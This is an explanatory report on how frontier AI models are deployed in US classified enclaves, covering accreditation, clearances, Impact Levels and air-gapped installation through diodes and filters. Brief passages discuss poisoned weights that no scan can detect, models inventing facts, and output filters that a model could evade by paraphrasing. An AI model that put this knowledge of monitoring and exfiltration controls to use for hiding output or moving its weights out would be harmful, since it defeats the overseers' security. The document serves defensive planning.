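# Secure compute enclaves for running frontier AI models in defense and intelligence work

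## What is a secure compute enclave, and why put a frontier model in one?

An intelligence analyst cannot paste Secret reports into a public chatbot, because that would send the text over the internet to company computers that aren't approved to hold it. To use a model on those reports, the analyst needs one that runs where the reports are already stored.

A secure compute enclave is a set of computers isolated physically and by network from its surroundings, with its own rules on who and what may enter or leave. Since 2024 the US armed forces and intelligence agencies have been putting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, into such enclaves. The models come from private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The data belongs to the government, and the computers may belong to the government or to another company. Most of the difficulties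 with these enclaves come from this division of ownership.

### The parts of an enclave

Moving a model into an enclave mostly means moving the files that hold its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND, a US research organization, says weights "encode the core capabilities of an AI model" and points to the large investments in data, algorithms and computing power behind them. Copying the finished files costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.

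Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. For a large model, it requires accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs, built for the arithmetic AI models use. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone contains the accelerators and the fast networks that join them. The data storage zone holds the large volumes of data that models consume and produce. Users enter through the access zone, which checks their identity and connects the center to outside networks. Administrators configure and monitor the machines from the management zone.

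An enclave has the same four zones, but its access zone leads to a classified network or a room of terminals instead of the internet. Many commercial AI services use retrieval-augmented generation, which Guo and Tomlinson describe, to fetch documents from outside sources while composing an answer. But a model in an enclave can search only material that someone has already brought in.

The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, which means that a system has no network connection to the outside. To move data across the gap, a person copies it to a removable device such as a USB drive and carries it over, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains. An air gap therefore limits the traffic to a few people and objects that guards can check, but those people and objects are still a way in and out of the system.

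A SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility) is a space built and accredited for handling intelligence secrets. It can be a permanent suite in a headquarters, a compartment on a ship or a hotel room fitted out for a traveling official. A SCIF is defined by its walls, doors and clearances, and many contain no AI hardware, so the term doesn't mean the same thing as "enclave," though people sometimes use the two interchangeably. An enclave that processes the most closely held intelligence must be inside a SCIF, as must the screens where analysts read the answers.

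### The levels of secrecy

US law classifies information by the harm a leak could do. Under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage.

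Two more categories fall outside these classification levels. Controlled unclassified information is unclassified material that agencies must still protect, such as tax records or the technical drawings of some military parts. Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, derives from intelligence sources and methods, and only people admitted to a particular compartment may see it. SCI is an extra restriction that can apply to information at any level, though it is often mistaken for a level above Top Secret.

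The same order requires anyone who extracts or summarizes classified information to carry the original markings forward, so a model's summary of Secret reports belongs on a Secret system too. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the combination reveals a connection that the separate items do not. Agencies want these models to find connections across thousands of documents, so a model could turn harmless inputs into a sensitive output. This is a reason to run it in an enclave even when no single file seems to require one.

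### What the 2025 AI Action Plan recommends

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, released on July 23, 2025, makes the official case for such facilities under the heading "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". It argues that AI systems are already well suited to processing raw intelligence data and may become far more capable, so agencies will probably use them with some of the government's most sensitive data. The data centers must therefore be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors" (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

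The first recommendation is that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST lead the work of creating new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, together with industry and federally funded research centers. The second is that the government "advance agency adoption of classified compute environments" for AI work. The passage gives no deadline or budget for either.

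Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* pointed out on the day the plan was released that it only recommends actions, and the law firm Latham & Watkins likewise describes it as not formally binding on agencies. The standard of protection is also far more ambitious than the two recommendations suggest. Resistance to the most capable states roughly corresponds to Security Level 5 (SL5) on RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach SL5, with work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities, which implies that agencies cannot yet buy that protection.

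Work on the standards was still at an early stage a year later. In July 2026 NIST held a two-day workshop, which staff of the Pentagon's supercomputing program helped to organize. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) announced the workshop as part of the agency's effort to write the standards that the plan had called for. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson came out the following week, with comments open until September 25. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a companion effort.

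The draft's more basic limitation for military purposes is that NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems expressly approve. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on cyber threats to warfighters and intelligence officers, national security systems are those that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. That includes practically every enclave under the plan's heading, so the draft does not by itself govern the facilities for which the plan called for standards.

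On June 5, 2026, the White House issued a directive with more force, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), addressed to the secretaries of War and Energy and the heads of the intelligence agencies, among others. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), it directs agencies to protect frontier models and the data centers that run them against foreign adversaries.

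### Three things that "assurance" can mean

People who favor enclaves often say that enclaves give "higher assurance" without specifying what they mean, which causes a good deal of confusion.

Security can mean data secrecy, where the government's files, users' questions and the answers all stay inside the enclave. The questions are sensitive because a rival who saw them would learn what the agency is looking for.

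It can also mean weight security, which is protecting the model from theft, malicious modification and sabotage, the dangers Nevo lists. The government worries about the developer as well as foreign spies. Chen (2026), in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*, reports that NSPM-11 bars companies from altering models in military use without prior approval. To the government, an unannounced update is a kind of tampering, even if the vendor considers it an improvement.

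It can also mean reliable behavior, where the model does what its users expect. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 asks for fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". The Action Plan acknowledges that this is hard, because engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. Its remedies include a research program under DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency) and a standard on "AI Assurance" for the intelligence agencies. These appear outside the section on data centers, which suggests that the plan does not rely on a secure building to solve the problem.

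An air-gapped enclave inside a SCIF might run a model that summarizes intercepted messages. If no message leaves the building for a year, data secrecy has held. But if an administrator with a valid clearance then copies the weights to a drive and sells them, weight security has failed, even though no intercepts have leaked. The model might also occasionally describe a meeting that no message mentions, and analysts might pass the claim on. This is a failure of the model's behavior, which the air gap does nothing to prevent.

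Tampering before delivery is worse still. If somebody poisoned the training data by planting material to make the model misbehave later, the enclave will protect the corrupted weights as well as it would protect sound ones.

Conversely, a developer's own data center might guard the weights well and run a carefully tested model, but the analyst still could not send it a Secret file. The aims can also conflict, because isolation that helps keep data secret can make bad behavior slower to find. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can watch for malfunctions and correct them quickly, but behind an air gap it sees only what the host reports.

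An agency could largely avoid the risk of theft by using an open-weight model, since its weights are already public, but tampering and unreliable behavior would matter as much as before. The Action Plan recommends such models partly because governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to closed vendors. The agencies have still gone to the trouble of bringing in closed commercial models, mainly, it seems, because they are more capable. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters he worries about troops being left with a model that has not "kept up with the frontier" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

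### Who owns the computers

The host is the organization that owns or operates the computers that run a model. Three kinds matter here, and they divide trust differently.

Government laboratories are the most self-contained. The Department of Energy's national laboratories, which are central to the US nuclear deterrent, have supercomputers, guarded sites and cleared staff. Los Alamos has run OpenAI's models on its Venado machine. The government controls both the data and the hardware, so the developer has to trust government staff with its model weights. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes these partnerships as an opportunity for defense research, but warns that they give cyber attackers more possible ways in and that uneven security practices could leave some of these open.

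Commercial clouds and contractors cleared for secret work are the second kind. A cloud company may run separate data centers for classified customers, which the Pentagon rates by Impact Level, and a contractor such as Palantir may build a model into a larger military product. The agency does not have to build and staff its own facility, but it depends on somebody else's machines. That dependence may be why the Action Plan recommends agreements with cloud providers that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

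Facilities in allied countries raise the most questions about control. The data belongs to the allied government, the model is usually American, and the machines may be located in the allied country but managed by an American company. The Action Plan encourages exporting complete packages of hardware, models, software and standards to allies, through deals that meet US-approved security requirements. In such a deal, the US government wants to keep the weights from leaking abroad, while the ally worries about whether an American company or the US government could read its secrets or switch off its model.

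### From 2024 to late 2026

The practice is only a few years old. In May 2024, Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-4 available to US intelligence agencies on a cloud isolated from the internet, the first widely reported case of a major language model running that way. That October, a memorandum from President Biden's White House (2024) guided agencies on using AI in national security systems while protecting civil liberties, privacy and safety. NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced it in 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

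By then the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, one of its main suppliers. Vincent reports that Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides went to court. In September 2026 Michael said that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other developers' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, regardless of its developer.

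Frontier models are also spreading on unclassified systems, where the rules are lighter but approval still takes time. The Pentagon cleared a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work on August 31, 2026, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Michael says Palantir's Maven Smart System, which was part of the classified migration, had switched models months earlier. Officials approve each system separately, so a more sensitive system can evidently get a new model before a less sensitive one.

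## Which approvals does an enclave need before it may run a model on secret data?

An enclave needs approval from several offices. One official accredits the room, another accepts the risk of running the computers in it, and a security agency decides whether the company and its staff may handle secrets. A commercial cloud service needs a further approval. Each official can rely on what the others have already checked, which saves work, but a delay in one approval also delays those that depend on it.

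The final approval before people can use the system is the authorization to operate (ATO), in which an official formally accepts the system's remaining risk.

### The building

According to a document in EverySpec, an online library of government standards, only sensitive compartmented information (SCI) always requires a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Secret or Top Secret information does not necessarily need one.

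The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, requires a Secret cloud in a military data center to be in a secure room approved for "open storage". This approval allows classified material to be left out of a safe when the staff go home. A data hall could hardly work without it, because server racks hold their data all night. The rule comes from DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), which contains most of the rules for Pentagon clouds.

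The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rule for sensitive compartmented information (SCI) in Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). Agencies may process, store, use or discuss SCI only in an accredited facility (SCIF). The head of each intelligence agency can accredit facilities or delegate the job to one named official. That official can't also grant waivers from the standard, so someone else must approve any exception. If a SCIF was accredited without a waiver, other agencies may use it without accrediting it again.

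The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the construction details. The standard wall has three layers of gypsum board on studs, with sound-absorbing fill, and runs from the true floor to the true ceiling. Open storage also requires steel mesh or plywood inside the wall, unless the site has outer layers of protection, such as a guarded base or a fenced compound. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes at a site with those outer layers, or within five minutes at a site without them.

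Any duct larger than about 96 square inches needs bars or a grille, and the specifications call for as few openings in the perimeter as possible. This makes it harder to supply the large amounts of power and cooling that a hall full of accelerators needs.

Electronic equipment also gives off stray electromagnetic signals, which someone outside might use to reconstruct the data. The government calls this problem and its countermeasures TEMPEST. A certified specialist reviews the building plans and recommends measures such as foil inside the walls or breaks in metal pipes that could otherwise carry a signal out. The soundproofing rules apply where people discuss secrets, so they matter less in a machine hall, but the analysts' room next door will need to meet them.

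The accrediting official wants to see a construction security plan before work starts and completed facility and TEMPEST checklists at the end. The specifications also include a warning that manufacturers who advertise containers or modular rooms as "built to SCIF standards" may be wrong. Anyone planning to buy a prefabricated AI data center should probably take this warning seriously.

The rules a builder will have to meet in two years are less clear. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, described the 2025 update to the SCIF standards as the largest since 2010. They expected its radio shielding rules to force complete rebuilds of many existing SCIFs, and reported that contractors had to write compliance plans by the end of that year. A memo of May 4, 2026, withdrew the requirement for those plans. According to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, version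 1.5.1 of the specifications remains in force, a revised version is coming, and existing facilities may have to meet it. Cushman & Wakefield is a real-estate firm that benefits when clients build early, but the facts are consistent with its advice that the rules have become less certain without becoming looser. Officials also interpret the existing rules differently, according to SAME's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, so a design that satisfied one official may not satisfy another.

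### The computer system

An accredited room can still contain a badly secured computer, so the computer system needs its own authorization to operate (ATO). For military systems, the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets out the steps from design to ATO. The agency first categorizes the system by the harm a breach would do. It then selects matching security controls, puts them in place and has an assessor test them. An authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the agency monitors the system for as long as it runs.

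The controls come from SP 800-53, a NIST catalog of more than a thousand safeguards. For example, PS-3 requires the organization to screen people before giving them access, and IA-2 requires the system to identify each user.

A second document, CNSSI 1253, lists the controls a national security system needs. It is published by the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body. Officials rate a system separately for confidentiality (keeping data from the wrong people), integrity (preventing unauthorized changes) and availability (keeping the service running). A Secret cloud rates high on confidentiality and integrity, while each customer negotiates the availability it needs. "Overlays" add controls for special cases, such as classified or personal data.

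The authorizing official works mainly from three documents: the security plan describing how each control works, the assessor's report on which controls worked, and a dated plan for fixing the rest. The official can grant the authorization to operate (ATO), grant it with conditions, allow only testing, or refuse. Only a government official can make this decision, and it calls for judgment, so two officials could reasonably disagree about the same report.

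Intelligence agencies follow ICD 503, a directive first issued in 2008. It makes each agency's head responsible for the risk of the agency's information systems, lets the head appoint authorizing officials, and encourages agencies to accept one another's assessments. The technical standards are largely the same as the military's. An enclave for SCI needs approval under both ICD 503, which covers its computers, and ICD 705, which covers the room that houses them.

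In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-12, a memorandum on the security of national security systems. According to National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026), it makes NIST's cybersecurity standards the minimum for every such system unless CNSS decides otherwise. The memorandum also lets the director of the National Security Agency issue emergency directives, which bind contractors too. A company that runs an enclave for an agency could therefore have to change the enclave's configuration at short notice.

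### The Impact Levels, and what "IL7" means

FedRAMP, a government-wide program, lets federal agencies reuse one assessment of an unclassified cloud service instead of each starting from scratch. FedRAMP High is the strictest of its common baselines. The Pentagon adds its own controls to the FedRAMP baselines and sorts the results by Impact Level (IL), its scale for how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be.

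| Level | Data | Starting baseline | Provider staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and low-sensitivity unclassified | FedRAMP Moderate | Anyone suitably screened |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified | FedRAMP Moderate plus military controls | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons" |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High plus military controls | As for IL4 |
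| IL6 | Classified up to Secret | FedRAMP High plus controls for classified systems | US citizens only |

The Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, operates at IL5. IL6 requires much more, even though both levels start from FedRAMP High. An IL6 cloud must run on dedicated infrastructure, separate from the provider's other services, and users reach it over SIPRNet, the military's Secret network, or another approved circuit. Schellman, a company that assesses clouds at these levels, counts 618 controls in the IL6 baseline.

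The table stops at IL6 because DISA's public cloud security guide does. The guide covers missions up to Secret, leaves anything above that to other Pentagon policies, and mentions that the intelligence agencies offer approved clouds for higher classifications. An older guide on the Department of Defense's site has the same limit. When the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies in May 2026, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* referred to "Impact Level 7 (IL7)" environments, a term that neither it nor the DISA guide defines.

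Reporters describe IL7 in slightly different ways. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* says it covers clouds for Top Secret and other highly sensitive information. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* refers more vaguely to "highly restricted data". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) gives the most careful description, calling IL7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. It is safest to read IL7 as shorthand for "above Secret". Whether it includes SCI or special access programs (secret projects with their own lists of admitted people) depends on the speaker.

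When a company advertises a model as available at IL7, outsiders have no published rules to check the claim against, as they would for IL6, and two products with the IL7 label may have passed different reviews. NSPM-12 may eventually help, because it directed CNSS to issue cloud guidance for Secret, Top Secret, SCI and special access programs by September 10, 2026.

Signing an agreement with the Pentagon is also not an authorization. In May, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies had permission to run on classified networks or some were still working toward it.

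### People and companies

A company needs a facility clearance before it can hold classified information. Despite the name, the clearance is mostly a judgment about the company, including who owns it and whether foreigners could influence it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes that judgment for most military contractors.

The evidence includes a form about foreign ownership, control and influence, which has a question about any agreement with foreign persons. At a March 2026 meeting of a federal advisory committee on industrial security, industry representatives complained that answering this question can take months of internal coordination over irrelevant commercial deals (NISPPAC, 2026). AI developers with customers and investors in dozens of countries are likely to find it especially tedious.

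The company's staff also need clearances. At IL6, DISA requires at least a Tier 3 background investigation, which supports a Secret clearance. Staff whose misconduct could do damage across the government need the deeper Tier 5 investigation. Every provider must have at least five people investigated at Tier 5 so that it can hold higher-level meetings with officials. Even with a clearance, an engineer may see only the information the job requires.

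The head of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office told the same meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. Waiting is a bigger problem than rejection. DCSA had a backlog of 3,000 Tier 5 and 9,000 Tier 3 cases awaiting a final decision, partly because it had sped up investigations and sent many more finished cases to the people who decide them.

### The Energy Department's separate rules

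Los Alamos and the other nuclear weapons laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, so the Pentagon's Impact Levels don't apply there. DISA's guide describes the levels as "a DOD construct only". A laboratory could use the evidence behind an IL6 approval, but it couldn't treat the approval as its own.

Restricted Data differs from other secret data mainly in law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category, and the 1954 act of the same name kept and redefined it. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it, whereas an ordinary military secret becomes classified when an official decides that its release would do harm. In principle, a model that worked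 out an unpublished detail of weapon design from open physics papers could produce Restricted Data that nobody had marked. The laboratory would then need to handle the answer, and the machine that held it, under the rules for Restricted Data.

Access depends on the Department of Energy's own clearances. A Q clearance allows access to Restricted Data up to Top Secret for people whose work requires it, and the lower L clearance gives much narrower access. A software engineer with a Secret clearance from the Pentagon can't repair a model at Los Alamos on that clearance alone. The department no longer repeats Q investigations on a fixed schedule. Its representative told NISPPAC that it now reopens a case only when continuous vetting raises an alert.

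The department covers computers in its own cybersecurity order, Order 205.1, and has separate orders on physical protection, information security and personnel. Private contractors run the weapons laboratories, but a federal official accepts the risk of a classified system. The underlying catalogs are again NIST's and CNSS's, so much of the technical work carries over.

Some practical rules do not carry over. If information lands on a solid-state drive that isn't approved to hold it, someone must decide whether to clean or destroy the drive. The Energy Department told NISPPAC that it had settled procedures for a range of such cases. Industry representatives complained that progress had stalled on the military side, and a senior interagency committee is due to take up the issue. AI servers contain many expensive drives, so the procedures chosen could affect how much such a mistake costs.

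### One model, from contract to ATO

Suppose a developer wants a Navy planning staff to use its model on Secret documents. A cloud company already runs an IL6 cloud in a cleared commercial data center. The developer will install its model there and operate it as a software service.

The developer must first find a military organization to sponsor the service. It also needs a contract that involves classified work, because DCSA has no basis for granting a facility clearance without one. According to DISA's guide, a provider can't get an IL6 approval before winning a contract unless its service already sits in a cleared facility. The existing cloud meets that condition, but the developer and the staff with access to the system still need their own clearances.

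The developer can then point to the cloud host's existing evidence that the building, guards, physical servers, internal network and SIPRNet connection meet the rules. It also inherits the host's weaknesses, and it may lose its own approval if the host loses its approval.

The developer must itself account for everything it adds. It has to explain how the service checks users' hardware tokens, what it logs, how engineers patch the software that runs the model, who can change the weights, and what happens after a security incident. DISA won't accept the host's approval as a substitute, since an application can be insecure even if the cloud it runs on is secure.

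An accredited outside assessor tests these claims and writes a report. For a commercial data center at IL6, DISA and DCSA validate the report together. If they are satisfied, DISA's authorizing official signs a provisional authorization that covers only this service. DISA then lists the service in a catalog. STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* reproduces the rule that an organization with classified data must choose an IL6 service from that catalog.

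The Navy staff still can't use the model. A provisional authorization means the service is fit for other officials to consider, but the Navy's own authorizing official must issue the ATO. That official reads DISA's evidence and reviews what the Navy controls, such as who will have accounts, which documents they may load and how the contract divides responsibility. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) requires a written agreement on that division. If the official finds a risk too high, the Navy can add a safeguard or ask the developer for one. The official then signs the ATO.

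A Navy authorization to operate (ATO) normally covers use only within the Navy. An Army unit would need its own ATO, although the Pentagon can designate a computing service as an enterprise service and give it one ATO that every component can rely on.

The developer might avoid some of this work by licensing the weights to the cloud company, which would offer the model as part of its own service. The cloud company would have to put the addition through its own change review. Either way, approval is not permanent. The provider is reassessed every year and after any significant change. It must also give six months' notice of a change of owner, which AI companies could easily overlook when they merge or restructure.

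Approval time depends mostly on how much already exists. DCSA told a NISPPAC meeting that it took 64 days on average to authorize a contractor's classified computer system, against a limit of 90. The developer would need this authorization if it set up a Secret system in its own offices for engineers who support the model. A new room takes much longer. An industry representative at the same meeting put facility accreditation at 12 to 18 months, the range Stolley and colleagues also give. Cushman & Wakefield allows 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together.

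The DCSA average and the building times don't add up to a total because neither includes DISA's provisional authorization or the Navy's ATO. For comparison, ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon cleared it for unclassified work alone. A developer with cleared staff and a willing host could plausibly finish within a year, but one without them would probably take longer.

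### Attempts to make approval faster

Officials have long complained about these delays, and since 2025 they have tried to change several layers at once. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operate. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that it replaces the Risk Management Framework, which officials had vowed for months to "blow up". The change is less drastic than that phrase suggests, because the DoD CIO's chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, still includes the ATO, alongside automation, continuous monitoring and the reuse of others' assessments.

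Other changes address the shortage of approved space. A law for fiscal year 2025 set up a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's shared systems instead of building their own. DCSA has a version that stores no data at the contractor's site and covers the connection under a single authorization. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own open-storage areas if they follow DCSA's procedures. Separately, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reports that ODNI is drafting a policy framework and standards to speed up intelligence agencies' use of AI.

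In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, moved to address the contract trap with a plan described in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026). Startups in a chosen field of technology will send DIU product information, such as a roadmap, and may receive a low-cost prototype contract. DIU will then sponsor them for a facility clearance and hold it for more than a year. They could join classified discussions and learn what the military needs before they win a large contract. DCSA still decides whether each company qualifies.

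DCSA's chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said a new process for such companies had already cut clearance times by a factor of five to six. The process handles the facility, personnel and infrastructure requirements in parallel, and uses AI to sort and prioritize cases. Moore didn't say how long clearances took before, so it's unclear how many weeks a startup should now expect to wait.

Faster review may be weaker review. Officials under pressure to approve may stop asking awkward questions, and a Pentagon representative told NISPPAC that the word "no" does not exist in security policy. Relying on earlier approvals is also dangerous because, as DISA's guide warns, another agency may have accepted risks that the military should not. A hastily cleared startup with access to the same cloud would also be a useful target for a spy service that wants a model's weights.

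Defenders of the reforms reply that the old process was slow and not especially safe. An ATO was often treated "as an endpoint", a Navy official said in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*. A system could pass a thorough inspection and then become steadily less secure while its paperwork stayed in order. Continuous monitoring should catch more of these problems. Delay also puts the military at a disadvantage, because its adversaries don't "care about compliance", as Prescott Paulin of the Pentagon's research office argued at the event where DIU presented its plan.

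Paulin's point is weaker than it sounds, since those adversaries are the reason for the checks. Moore's is better, because doing three checks at the same time need not make any of them less thorough, and leaving a file in a queue doesn't improve security. Letting contractors approve their own storage areas is different because it removes the outside review before a room goes into use. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often DCSA inspects the rooms afterward.

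Speeding up one stage may also just shift the backlog to another, as DCSA found with its background investigations. Continuous monitoring is harder behind an air gap because the monitoring tools and the people who read their alerts must also be inside the enclave.

### What an ATO leaves open about the model

An ATO is good evidence about a system's defenses. The Navy official in the example would know who can log in to the model, whether the service records their activity, and how it would detect a change to the weights. New drafts, including NIST's analysis of AI data centers and a proposed standard for SL5, would add protections designed for AI hardware.

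Confidentiality, integrity and availability are properties of data and systems, and protecting them doesn't stop a model from making things up. The word "integrity" is especially misleading here, because a model can report a ship that doesn't exist even when its weights are exactly as the developer delivered them and all 618 controls are working.

The authorizing official can also require test results on accuracy or make it a condition that a person check every summary. These additions are at the official's discretion, and another official might not make them. A buyer who hears that a model "has an ATO" should therefore ask what the conditions were.

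A model's behavior can affect security. For example, a planner might be cleared for Secret but have no need to know about a particular operation. If the model can search every document on the system, it could reveal that operation when answering an innocent question, even though the planner can't open the file. An official who reviews the model as ordinary software might check the file permissions and miss this risk.

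Approval also depends on what the model will be used for, because under DISA's guide the authorizing official accepts the risk of a specific use. Suppose the planning staff gets an ATO for summarizing documents and later starts asking the model to rank targets. The weights, servers and security controls could all be the same, but a mistake would do far more damage. Whether the old ATO still covers the work depends on how narrowly its author described the use.

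## How does a model get onto an isolated network and answer questions there?

The developer in the Navy example still has to get its model into the Secret cloud. On an ordinary server, an engineer would download the files and start the software the same afternoon. The Secret cloud can't download anything from the internet, so somebody has to collect all the files in advance, move them onto the isolated network and prove that nobody altered them on the way.

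Developers of closed models publish little about how they install and run them on isolated networks. The most detailed public descriptions come from software manuals and small contractors, and they mostly cover open-weight models. The steps for a closed model are probably similar, with more precautions against theft.

### Packing the bundle

Weights can't run by themselves, so Precision Federal, a small US contractor, packs them with the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens, the short pieces the model processes), the serving software that runs the model, installation scripts and a small set of test questions. The bundle also records which chip drivers the software needs. Engineers lock every component to an exact version, because a missing library could mean another transfer onto the isolated network.

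Many programs also contact their maker over the internet without the user noticing, for example to check a license. GitLab, which sells tools for programmers, requires a special offline license for isolated installations. At an event that ClearanceJobs (2026) covered, CIA speakers told vendors to ask at the start whether a product will run in an air-gapped, classified environment, and not to assume that it will because it works elsewhere.

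The developer then computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file does. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. The enclave has to get that public key by a separate route, since an attacker who replaced the whole bundle could otherwise include their own public key, and every check would pass.

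The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends a fuller inventory that also covers the safety classifier, any later modifications to the model, the tools that compressed the weights, and the license for each part. The licenses matter because a model that several parties have fine-tuned in turn may carry a clause from the original model's license that the agency never agreed to.

Before the bundle leaves the unclassified side, staff scan it for malicious software, which works reasonably well for programs. Some older file formats for weights can also hide code that runs when someone opens the file, so Precision Federal uses one called safetensors, which holds only the numbers and a description of their arrangement. But no scanner can tell from a trillion numbers whether somebody trained the model to misbehave. The signature can't rule this out either, because it shows who sent the model,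 and the sender may not know that the training data was poisoned.

### Diodes and filters

The simplest way to get a model onto an isolated network is to carry it in on a drive. Staff encrypt the drive, send the decryption key separately and log everyone who handles it. Cloudera's *Downloading and uploading Model Repositories for an air-gapped environment* describes this routine for the company's data software. An administrator downloads the model on a specially connected computer, transfers the files by hand and uploads them to storage on the isolated network.

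A cross-domain solution is a controlled device or service that moves data between networks of different classification. It often includes a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical fiber runs from a transmitter on the less secret network to a receiver on the more secret one. The receiving end has no transmitter, so nothing can return through the fiber, even if an attacker controls the software at both ends.

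Normal file transfers don't work over a diode because they need the receiving computer to acknowledge what has arrived and request anything missing. Instead, a computer on the sending side accepts the file in the usual way, adds redundant data, and sends it through the diode to another computer, which rebuilds the file. If too much data gets lost, an operator must notice the failure and resend the file.

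The diode controls only the direction in which data travels, so it would let a virus through too. Content filters inspect the file itself. They check that its format matches its name, remove risky parts such as embedded scripts, and may build a clean copy that keeps only the expected fields. This suits small, predictable files such as ship position reports. With model weights, a filter can confirm the number and size of the tables, but almost any values could be legitimate, so the reviewers must rely mainly on the signature and the hashes.

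Sending data out of the enclave is a greater risk to secrecy than bringing data in. Filters scan outgoing text for classification markings and forbidden terms, and a person often reviews the text as well. A language model could easily paraphrase a secret without using any forbidden term, so human review matters more for its output than for a fixed-format message. Some designers also cap how much data can leave, mainly to slow any theft of the model's weights.

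### Checking, loading and logging

On the secret side, staff recompute every hash, check the signature and run the test questions before putting the new version into use. The test questions can catch faults that the hashes miss. For example, a driver that doesn't suit the local chips could garble the answers even if every file is intact. Precision Federal then enters the model in a classified registry, and administrators can configure the machines to refuse any unregistered model.

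The remaining work generally follows the order in GitLab's instructions. The administrator loads the software packages into an internal library and the weights into internal storage, then starts a gateway and a serving program called vLLM. The administrator then connects the two, adds the model to the list that users see, and tests the whole installation. vLLM copies the weights from storage into the accelerators' memory, dividing them among the chips if they don't fit on one.

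Analysts reach the accelerators only through the gateway, which checks their identity and passes on their questions, along with any documents the system has found for them. The gateway can also log the user, the time, the model version and the documents.

These logs are as secret as the questions in them, so they stay on the isolated network, and only cleared staff can check them for misuse or malfunctions. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, reports that secure systems often erase questions and answers at the end of a session. Erasing them limits what a later intruder could find, but makes it harder for an investigator to learn who asked about a particular source months earlier. An agency can clear the model's working memory and keep a separate audit record, which it must then guard very closely.

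### How many accelerators the model needs

Developers rarely publish how many weights, or parameters, their closed models have, so this estimate uses an assumed one trillion, stored at one byte each. The weights then take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If each accelerator has 96 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone need at least 11 accelerators (1,000 ÷ 96 ≈ 10.4).

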